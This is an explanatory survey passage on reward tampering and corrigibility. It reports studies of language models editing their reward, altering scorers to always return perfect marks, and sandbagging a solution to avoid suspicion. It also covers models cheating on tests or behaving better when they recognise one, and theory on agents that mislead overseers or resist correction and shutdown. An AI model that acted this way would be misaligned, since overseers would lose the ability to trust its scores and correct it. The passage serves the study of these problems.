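In an earlier study, from 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of tasks to see whether they would progress from flattery to editing their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the models tampered with their reward only in very rare cases, and getting them to do so took a carefully designed sequence of tasks. *Alignment Tampering* adds that the files the models edited defined a reward that the actual training did not use. Training therefore had not rewarded the edits, which were an extension of habits learned elsewhere.

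Models trained to exploit their rewards openly can also behave worse in situations unlike their training, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) as part of the evidence. Telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed can reduce this effect but does not always prevent it.

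A few reports also describe recent models manipulating their scores in tests. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. Højmark and colleagues describe another case from Anthropic's report, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. These cases show that the model could do such things, but they don't establish how often it would.

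### What a model believes about its grader

A model may behave well only because it expects its grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

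They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards a behaviour *f*, while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They then measured:

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants *f*).

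A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Graders and users have to disagree about *f* for the gap to show this, because a model that learns only that graders like *f* may infer that users like it too.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, with about 300 trials per condition. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

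| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also tended to grow during training on 14 sets of coding tasks, where the preferences concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

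To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known habits. They trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a second model trained this way, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

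These findings are some evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. In the o3 run, more training made the model's behaviour depend more on what it thought the grader wanted. But the promise test did not make the model choose between the reward and the completed task, and Turner's definition requires that choice. One transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, comes closer to showing such a choice. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and it answered 4 because stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

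The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the percentages may not apply to the model OpenAI released. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. The model's written reasoning may not settle this. By the end of this kind of training, OpenAI found some reasoning about grading so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude, for example, that the test rewards following dangerous instructions.

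Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a search for similar signs in a model's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into short sentences. The tool can be wrong, so Anthropic checked its results with another method. In coding tasks where Anthropic thought the model could exploit an AI grader, signs that the model was thinking about a grader became more common during training, although the model rarely mentioned the grader in its text.

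When Anthropic suppressed this internal activity, the model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that these habits had raised its scores from the grader. Anthropic considers the effects mostly superficial and found much less of this activity in its staff's everyday use of the model. The version it analysed differed from the one it released.

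### Flawed tests and low rates of cheating

Evaluators have also measured how often recent models exploit flawed tests, and the results vary widely. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model tested with the same software, and that this cheating included attempts to learn what a hidden test contained.

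In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios designed to catch cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and any other shortcut that crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent freed disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. The 62.8% therefore does not measure how often Gemini tampered with its reward or manipulated people.

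A low rate may also mean that a model recognizes the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed programming test that nobody had designed as a trap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

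High rates need similar care, because researchers often choose conditions that make the behaviour likely. Williams and colleagues gave the best ratings to harmful answers, but the model still gave independent users appropriate advice. Africa and Ting let models set their own rewards, and the models graded themselves less generously when their grades did not affect those rewards. Training can produce systems that mislead people or inflate their scores, sometimes within a few rounds, but these experiments do not show that every system scored by people will acquire the goal of influencing them.

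## Judging plans by the present evaluator

The language models that graded their own work inflated their grades because whatever number they wrote became their reward. An agent has no incentive to inflate its grades if it judges the effects of changing a grade, or a grading program, by the standard it had before the change. A present-evaluator agent does this by predicting the futures its plans would lead to and scoring them with its current evaluator.

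Suppose the company replaces Hugh's ratings with a program trained on his old ones, running on a server the assistant can reach. The backups are broken again, and the assistant can either repair them or edit the program so that it returns 10 for everything. A reward maximizer predicts the number it will receive under each plan, finds 8 for the repair and 10 for the edit, and edits the program. A present-evaluator agent runs the unedited program on a description of each future. The program might return 8 for the future with working backups and 2 for the one with broken backups and an altered file, so the assistant repairs the backups.

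### Using the evaluator instead of predicting it

Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, and express it as a change to the sum the agent maximizes. Let *k* be the step at which the agent is choosing, and let *t* run over the later steps. The agent maximizes the expected value of one of these sums:

- reward maximizer: Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>)
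- present-evaluator agent: Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ<sub>*k*</sub>)

The two objectives differ only in a subscript. A reward maximizer can increase its total reward by changing the later parameters Θ<sub>*t*</sub>, but it can't change Θ<sub>*k*</sub>, which is already fixed when the agent chooses.

In rocks and diamonds, the gridworld whose reward function starts out favouring rocks by mistake, the new subscript changes the ranking of the plans. With one diamond and two rocks available, as before, each plan earns the following per step once the objects are in place:

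| Plan | Score from the evaluator then in force | Score from the starting evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then gather diamonds | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user and gather rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set both parameters to +1 and gather everything | 3 | 1 |

The agent no longer gains by setting both parameters to +1, because its starting evaluator counts the diamond as a loss. But the same evaluator ranks the designers' intended plan last.

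Demski compares the change with the difference between mentioning a function and using it. An agent mentions its evaluator when it treats it as an object in the world and predicts its output. It uses the evaluator when it applies it to an imagined future. Tampering with the evaluator changes the predicted output, but not the result of applying the agent's current evaluator to that future.

Reward maximizers have an incentive to wirehead, which means taking control of their own reward, like the rats that pressed a button to stimulate their brains. Demski calls the incentive to hack whatever system supplies the reward "the easy problem of wireheading" in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Agents that judge plans by their present evaluator solve this problem, but a harder one remains when the evaluator itself comes from human feedback, which the agent may be able to influence.

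### From Gödel machines to a proof

Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that making the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search for something better. The program judges both options by its current utility function, so it can replace that function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

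This rule protects the formula for utility, but not the source of its inputs. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A machine that could feed itself high inputs might prove that doing so was useful, without needing to change its utility function. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best strategy is to repeat one pleasure-giving action as fast as possible. In such environments, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

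In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argues that a reinforcement learner's goal of maximizing expected reward does not match human goals. Everitt and colleagues count Dewey among those who discussed the present-evaluator solution. Dewey also introduced the term "observation-utility", but its meaning has shifted. Dewey used it for an agent that maximizes a function of its whole history of observations and actions. Demski uses it for an agent that assesses plans with its current utility function, emphasizing which function the agent applies rather than what the function takes as input.

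Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the solution succeeds. They assume that an agent can replace its own utility function at any step. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command sets its utility to 1, the maximum, in every situation. What the agent does next depends on how it calculates the value of a plan:

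| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force later | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The policy it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent submits the command. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ between 0 and 1, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no plan can do better. It may then care only about surviving to enjoy this utility, which could make it hard to stop.

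The ignorant agent leaves the effects of self-modification out of its calculation. A plan that includes the command has the same value as an otherwise identical plan without it, so the agent might or might not submit the command. For the same reason, it might also damage its own circuits.

The realistic agent recognizes that its future self would play worse chess after the command, since that self would be satisfied with any move. The proof generalizes this reasoning. If a new policy would act worse, by the present utility function, after some observation the agent considers possible, then the agent gets a higher expected value by making the same move and keeping its present policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects the new policy. Repeating the argument at every step shows that each policy the agent adopts acts as well as the original would have, at least in the situations that actually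 arise. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own calculations.

As with Gödel machines, the proof covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. If the chess agent's utility is the reward that the chess program reports, the agent may still alter the program to report wins.

### Why the agent may resist correction

The proof doesn't require the present utility function to be good, so a realistic agent will also refuse to replace a bad one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove any built-in habit of exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

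In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes the same difficulty for agents that learn their values. Such an agent needs some initial motivation to learn at all, but most motivations give it a reason to prevent further changes to them. The problem is worse if the agent learns on the job, because it then acts on its current values and has many opportunities to affect what it learns next.

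The 2016 proofs consider only changes that the agent makes to itself. In their later analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues also let a user change the reward function. A present-evaluator agent can then undo its own work. For example, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after the user corrects the reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and distinguish agents that account for it when planning from agents that ignore it.

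An agent that plans for such changes treats its later selves almost as other agents with goals of their own. Its present evaluator can't be affected, but its action can still raise its score along this path:

*A*<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → *A*<sub>2</sub> → *S*<sub>3</sub> → *R*<sub>3</sub>

The agent can affect the next evaluator Θ<sub>2</sub>, which affects its own next action and so a later state that the present evaluator will score. The agent does best if its later self pursues the same objective. According to Claim 2, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function counts as preserved, even if its code changes, as long as every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one.

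In rocks and diamonds, an optimal agent of this kind leaves the parameters alone, walks around the user and gathers rocks. It has no reason to tamper with its reward function to get a higher score, but it has a reason to stop the user from repairing that function.

The same thing can happen in the company. Suppose the program gives one point per closed complaint and the assistant closes 100 a day without reading them. Hugh would like to install a program that rewards careful answers, after which the assistant would close 20 a day. By the present program's standard, that would lower its score by 80 points a day. Hugh's good opinion doesn't add to the score, but the assistant benefits from keeping him ignorant, because he won't replace the program if he never hears about the unread complaints. If the program keeps learning from his new ratings, the assistant also has a reason to steer those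 ratings towards the present standard. So it may have an incentive to mislead Hugh even though none of his ratings enter its score.

### Agents that ignore coming changes

An agent that ignores future changes to its evaluator avoids this incentive. It chooses each action as if its present evaluator would guide all its later actions. If the evaluator changes, the agent then plans with the new one. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that people could interrupt safely. Their algorithms optimize as if interruptions had no effect on later behaviour.

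In this agent's calculation, changing Θ<sub>2</sub> does not change *A*<sub>2</sub>, which removes the path that gave the planning agent a reason to protect its evaluator. According to Claim 3, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if two of the three assumptions hold. An optimal agent in rocks and diamonds starts out intending to gather rocks, walks across the user's cell instead of avoiding it, and then gathers diamonds as the designers intended. It does not step on the parameter cells.

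This good result depends partly on the layout. The user stands next to the agent's starting cell, so an agent that doesn't care about being corrected gets corrected on its way to the rocks. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks instead. If a parameter cell lay on the shortest route, the agent would have no reason to go around it either. An agent that is indifferent to correction doesn't seek it, so the overseer has to notice the mistake and act.

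Everitt and colleagues think the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its evaluator from accidents or that the user can change the evaluator. If a disk failure were about to corrupt the assistant's evaluator, an agent that planned for the change would have a reason to prevent the corruption, while one that ignored the change would not. If people expect to correct the evaluator, an agent that ignores changes to it seems clearly safer.

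Judging plans by the present evaluator is also simpler to compute. An agent that plans for changes to its evaluator has to predict future evaluators and work backwards from the last step. It must find what its later self would do under each possible evaluator before it can judge an earlier action. An agent that ignores these changes only has to predict the states each policy would lead to and score them with its present evaluator.

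Common learning algorithms may already differ in whether they plan for changes. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may do so naturally, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action next, may naturally ignore changes. If so, designers who choose an algorithm for its speed may also unknowingly decide whether the agent resists correction.

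### Three assumptions about the reward function

Claims 2 and 3 both require the reward function to be private and state-based, and Claim 2 also requires it to be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues point out that these assumptions are easy to miss without a causal diagram, where each corresponds to a missing arrow.

A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It is not private if somebody else can read it. Suppose a supplier will sign a contract only with an assistant whose reward function rewards honest dealing. The assistant may then change its reward function to win the contract, because its present function scores the contract well. Ignoring future changes to the function doesn't prevent this, since the supplier reacts to the function itself and not to what the assistant does later.

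A reward function is uninformative if the agent can't learn anything from changes to it about how the world will develop. If the changes are informative, an agent that plans for them may tamper with its evaluator to see how the user reacts. For instance, the assistant might alter the scoring program because the way Hugh repairs it would reveal which systems he considers most likely to fail. An agent that ignores changes can also avoid this problem if it assumes that its later selves won't see the new reward function.

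A reward function is state-based if its score for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step, and not on which reward function is then in force. Designers might deliberately break this assumption to prevent tampering, for example by subtracting 10 points at every step where the evaluator differs from the original. But the penalty would apply to Hugh's corrections as well as the assistant's own edits, so an agent would have a reason to stop him even if it ignored the effect of a new evaluator on its later actions. Everitt and colleagues (2016) note that punishing all self-modification would also rule out useful changes, and that a realistic agent doesn't need the punishment to avoid harmful ones.

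None of these assumptions is likely to hold perfectly outside a gridworld. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging case by case how badly each fails.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

The present evaluator can still be fooled. If it scores futures by what a camera will show, the agent can get a high score by planning to put a picture in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper discusses two remedies for input tampering.

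One remedy is to give the reward function the agent's entire history of observations and actions. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a reward function exists that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy, and so never rewards tampering (Claim 7). In the gridworld with fake diamonds, this function would reward the agent only if it took one step up, then moved right and then stopped. Anyone who could write this function would already know the solution and could program the agent to carry it out. The claim shows that the history contains enough information to penalize tampering, but not how to write a useful reward function.

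The other remedy is to compute the reward from what the agent believes about the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, introduces it with the example of his dogs. He cannot see them but is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not about what he can see of them. A film on television shows him false images without changing what he believes about the dogs.

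Hibbard tests the idea in a small world with three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them and earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at each step. The agent can also use a delusion box to set its own observations. Once it has learned how the world works, its expected utility at each step is the probability it assigns to its best guess. Using the box would hide the two variables from which it infers the third, so it would miss the occasional departures from the pattern and guess less accurately. It therefore doesn't use the box.

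The agent gains nothing by deceiving itself here, because its score depends on having accurate beliefs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a similar example in which an agent that keeps control of its observations ends up with a long-run utility of 0.5, no better than random guessing. This is consistent with Ring and Orseau's argument that reinforcement learners will use a delusion box, since their agents computed utility from observations alone.

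Hibbard acknowledges the demonstration's limits. It consists of examples, not a proof for a general class of agents. In a world with no randomness, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose its reason to keep its sensors clear. The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They might specify a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and rely on the agent to match "John Smith" and "healthy" to things in its model, but it may find no match or several.

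The advantage would be considerable for Hugh's assistant, which knows that the backups are broken, whatever it writes in its summary. An evaluator that read the assistant's beliefs would score the broken backups, so the misleading summary would earn nothing extra.

But the evaluator has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident that the backups work and represents this as (0.9, 0.1), and the evaluator uses the first number as the reward. After further training, the assistant might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Its reward would then fall from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the backups nor its confidence had changed.

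An agent that plans for changes to its predictive model, the part that produces its beliefs, may have an instrumental goal to preserve that model (Claim 8). It could instead accept the new model and change its reward function to match. An agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

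Even with a stable model, the agent may find a belief state that the evaluator wrongly scores as success. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the evaluator can accurately infer from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has completed the task. The beliefs must also contain this information. Learning to predict observations doesn't require a model to track something that no observation will ever reveal. In the gridworld, it does require tracking the real diamonds, because trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes and clears the agent's view.

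The beliefs in a large neural network aren't labeled. Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internal activity into sentences is a step towards reading them, but it makes mistakes. If an evaluator relied on the tool, the agent would have a reason to find beliefs that the tool mistranslates.

### A human evaluator is not in hand

A present-evaluator agent needs an evaluator that it can apply to any future it imagines. A reward function written as a program works because the agent can run it as often as it needs to. Hugh doesn't meet this condition, because the assistant can't run his judgement on thousands of imagined futures. It can describe a few of them to him, but this takes up his time, and the descriptions give it a way to influence his answers.

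The company can install only a stand-in that has learned from the ratings Hugh has given so far, including his mistakes. An agent that planned for changes to the stand-in would have a reason to defend those mistakes, and an agent that ignored such changes would act on the mistakes until somebody corrected the stand-in. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function, and they concede in their 2016 paper that protecting a utility function from change helps little if the function was poor to start with. Designers who want the agent to follow Hugh's judgement can instead have it treat his wishes as a hidden fact to learn about, or have it choose the action he would rate highest.

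## Treating the overseer's wishes as a hidden fact

Hugh can't rate every future the assistant imagines, but what he says and does is evidence of what he wants. The assistant's objective can be to satisfy those wishes, which it doesn't know, rather than to earn high ratings. A rating of 9 then matters only because it changes what the assistant believes about Hugh's wishes, and so what it does next.

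### A game with one hidden parameter

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. In the game, a parameter θ describes what the human wants. θ is fixed before the game starts, and only the human sees it. At each step the players observe the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ). The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the human.

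In one example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and only the human's items counted, the human would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to send a better signal. Under the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either goal.

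These strategies assume that the players can agree on a code beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow one.

### Why false evidence is worthless to the agent

Suppose the assistant thinks Hugh is equally likely to want complaints answered carefully or quickly. Quick answers are easier, so an agent scored on his verdict might talk him into saying "quickly". An agent whose objective is θ gains nothing by this. It knows that its coaxing would have produced the same answer whichever he wanted, so its belief stays at 50%. It has also lost the chance to hear a sincere answer and act on it.

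Everitt and colleagues call this design direct learning. If *D*<sub>2</sub> stands for what the user tells the agent at step 2, the data can affect the reward only along this path:

*D*<sub>2</sub> → *A*<sub>2</sub> → *S*<sub>3</sub> → *R*<sub>3</sub>

The data affect the reward through the agent's own later action. According to Claim 4, the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This assumes that the data are private, reveal nothing about how the world will develop and don't enter the reward directly. In the rocks and diamonds example, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds.

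Claim 4 doesn't specify how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. Hugh's dislike of interrogation is presumably part of θ, so the assistant would count it as a reason not to interrogate him, but it would have to rely on its estimate of that dislike from before the interrogation.

The argument also covers only what Hugh says, not what he sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that earlier analyses of such games assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a result that without this assumption, the game can give an AI system an incentive to tamper with the human's observations. The human and the system still share a reward, so the tampering is not an attempt to get better ratings. Sharing a goal with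 Hugh evidently does not guarantee that the assistant will leave his information alone.

### Learning processes an agent can steer

The protection disappears if the designers define the agent's goal as whatever a learning process ends up producing. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe such a process as a rule that takes the complete history *h* of actions and observations and assigns a probability to each possible reward function *R*. They call the process uninfluenceable if these probabilities come from beliefs about the environment μ, which the agent did not choose:

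P(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*)

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function μ makes correct. A process meets the weaker condition of being unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over possible histories, is the same whatever policy it follows.

In one example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 points under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point under the doctor's. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career the child adopts.

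| Whom the child asks | Score by the banker's function | Score by the doctor's function | Function the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher by either function. But the child compares a score of 9 for asking the mother and adopting the banker's function with a score of 1 for asking the father and adopting the doctor's, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can produce such a choice if one relabels the reward functions suitably.

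Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

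Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small gridworld version of the career example, in which each step costs 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them. It could predict their answer, but its learning process counted only answers it had actually heard. Until it asked, that process gave each career a probability of one half, so the agent went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 points by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

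### The reward Hugh would have specified

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message achieves nothing.

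Everitt and colleagues replace "had nobody switched it on" with a fixed policy, π<sup>safe</sup>, which the designers choose because it has little influence on the user. The agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>; Θ̃<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the actual state and Θ̃<sub>*t*</sub> is the evaluator that would have been in force if the agent had followed π<sup>safe</sup>. According to Claim 5, which assumes that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

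The program that awarded one point per closed complaint gave a present-evaluator assistant a reason to hide the unread complaints from Hugh. Now suppose π<sup>safe</sup> is the policy of forwarding every log to Hugh and doing nothing else. From past experience, the assistant predicts that after reading the logs Hugh would install a program that rewards careful answers, and it scores itself by that program from the start. Hiding the logs would not change which program Hugh would have installed after reading them.

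The same feature can make the agent ignore a real correction. Suppose the assistant starts issuing refunds that break the company's rules, and Hugh changes the program to penalize this. Under π<sup>safe</sup> the assistant would have issued no refunds and Hugh would not have made the change, so the assistant may disregard it. Direct learners can also ignore corrections they judge uninformative. This is sensible when the correction is a mistake, but the agent may be mistaken instead. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance.

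### Where the link between behaviour and wishes comes from

A direct learner needs a likelihood, which is a rule giving the probability that Hugh would say or do something if his wishes were θ. It can't learn this rule from data, because it never observes θ or the rewards that follow from θ. If Hugh rates a rude letter 9, he may like rudeness and rate accurately, or he may dislike rudeness and have skimmed the letter. Many ratings would help the assistant predict his next one, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both can predict the same ratings. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer must specify the likelihood.

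A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(*a* | θ) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*a*; θ))

Here *Q*(*a*; θ) is the value of action *a* to somebody with wishes θ, and β measures how reliably people choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a parameter of this kind in a simulated navigation task and found that the robot did best when it expected moderate noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that would have led to the same route.

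*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit. If an action is optimal under two goals, a robot that sees a perfectly rational person take it can remain uncertain about which goal the person has. For example, suppose the action is the only optimal one under the first goal and one of two optimal actions under the second. A robot that began with even odds would then assign the first goal a probability of only 2/3.

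The formula also fails for answers the agent has tampered with, since a coaxed or frightened person may not be noisily rational. An assistant using it would treat a coaxed "quickly" as if the person had said it freely. The earlier argument that false evidence is worthless assumed that the assistant interprets such evidence correctly, so it depends on the likelihood the designer specified. Counterfactual rewards avoid this problem because the agent can observe how users update reward functions and learn to predict those updates, provided that users would behave the same way under π<sup>safe</sup>.

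### Would such an agent let people switch it off?

Uncertainty about θ seems to give an agent a reason to accept correction. Let *U* be the value to Hugh of a plan the assistant is considering. If the assistant carries out the plan, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for Hugh's decision and Hugh blocks exactly the plans that would harm him, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least as high as either alternative, so the assistant loses nothing by letting him decide.

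Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can defeat this reasoning. In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the system's reward function makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A system with this error prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human says can dissuade it. In 5% of games, the system has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These losses lower the expected value by 2.5, and since the human can never win more than 2, the expected value is negative under every strategy.

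Adding an off switch does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because the fault leaves it with no reason to stop. Hard-coding obedience raises the human's expected value to 0.9. But if the system can avoid the states in which the switch works, the faulty version avoids them, and the expected value is negative again. Carey also tries rewarding the system for shutting down by as much as it would have expected to get from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if it slightly raises it. The theorems supporting deference assume that the system's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence, and the sign error violates that assumption. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that doesn't depend on the rest of the design being right.

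Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, set out in *The problem of fully updated deference*, applies even to an AI system without bugs. Suppose such a system considers three goals equally likely, and what serves one is worthless for the others. If it acts on a guess, it expects to achieve 1/3 of what is possible. If people who know the right goal could achieve 0.6 of what is possible, it does better to let them switch it off and take over. But it can do better still by staying on, learning the goal from them and then pursuing it with its own greater abilities. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve makes no difference, because the system maximizes the average over the remaining goals, as if it had one fixed goal.

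Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the cooperative game, replied in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that the objection assumes a system that gave people's true wishes a probability of zero from the start, and that designers should never allow this. He said that a system will act cautiously and ask permission as long as it can still learn, and that if its final goal differed from the true one by only 0.1%, people would probably still do far better than they could alone. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would end far from human values, and that the system would then resist attempts to change the rule.

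According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. If the true wishes are among its hypotheses and its likelihood is right, its refusal to be switched off may serve people well. But the designers supply the likelihood, and in Carey's example one wrong sign is enough to cause the problem. As a partial remedy, Everitt and colleagues would have the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, like the agents that ignore future changes of evaluator. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing a faulty learning process.

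### When the wishes themselves can change

So far θ has been a fact that the agent can discover but not alter. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the agent's actions change θ. They define θ as a person's cognitive state, including any beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things.

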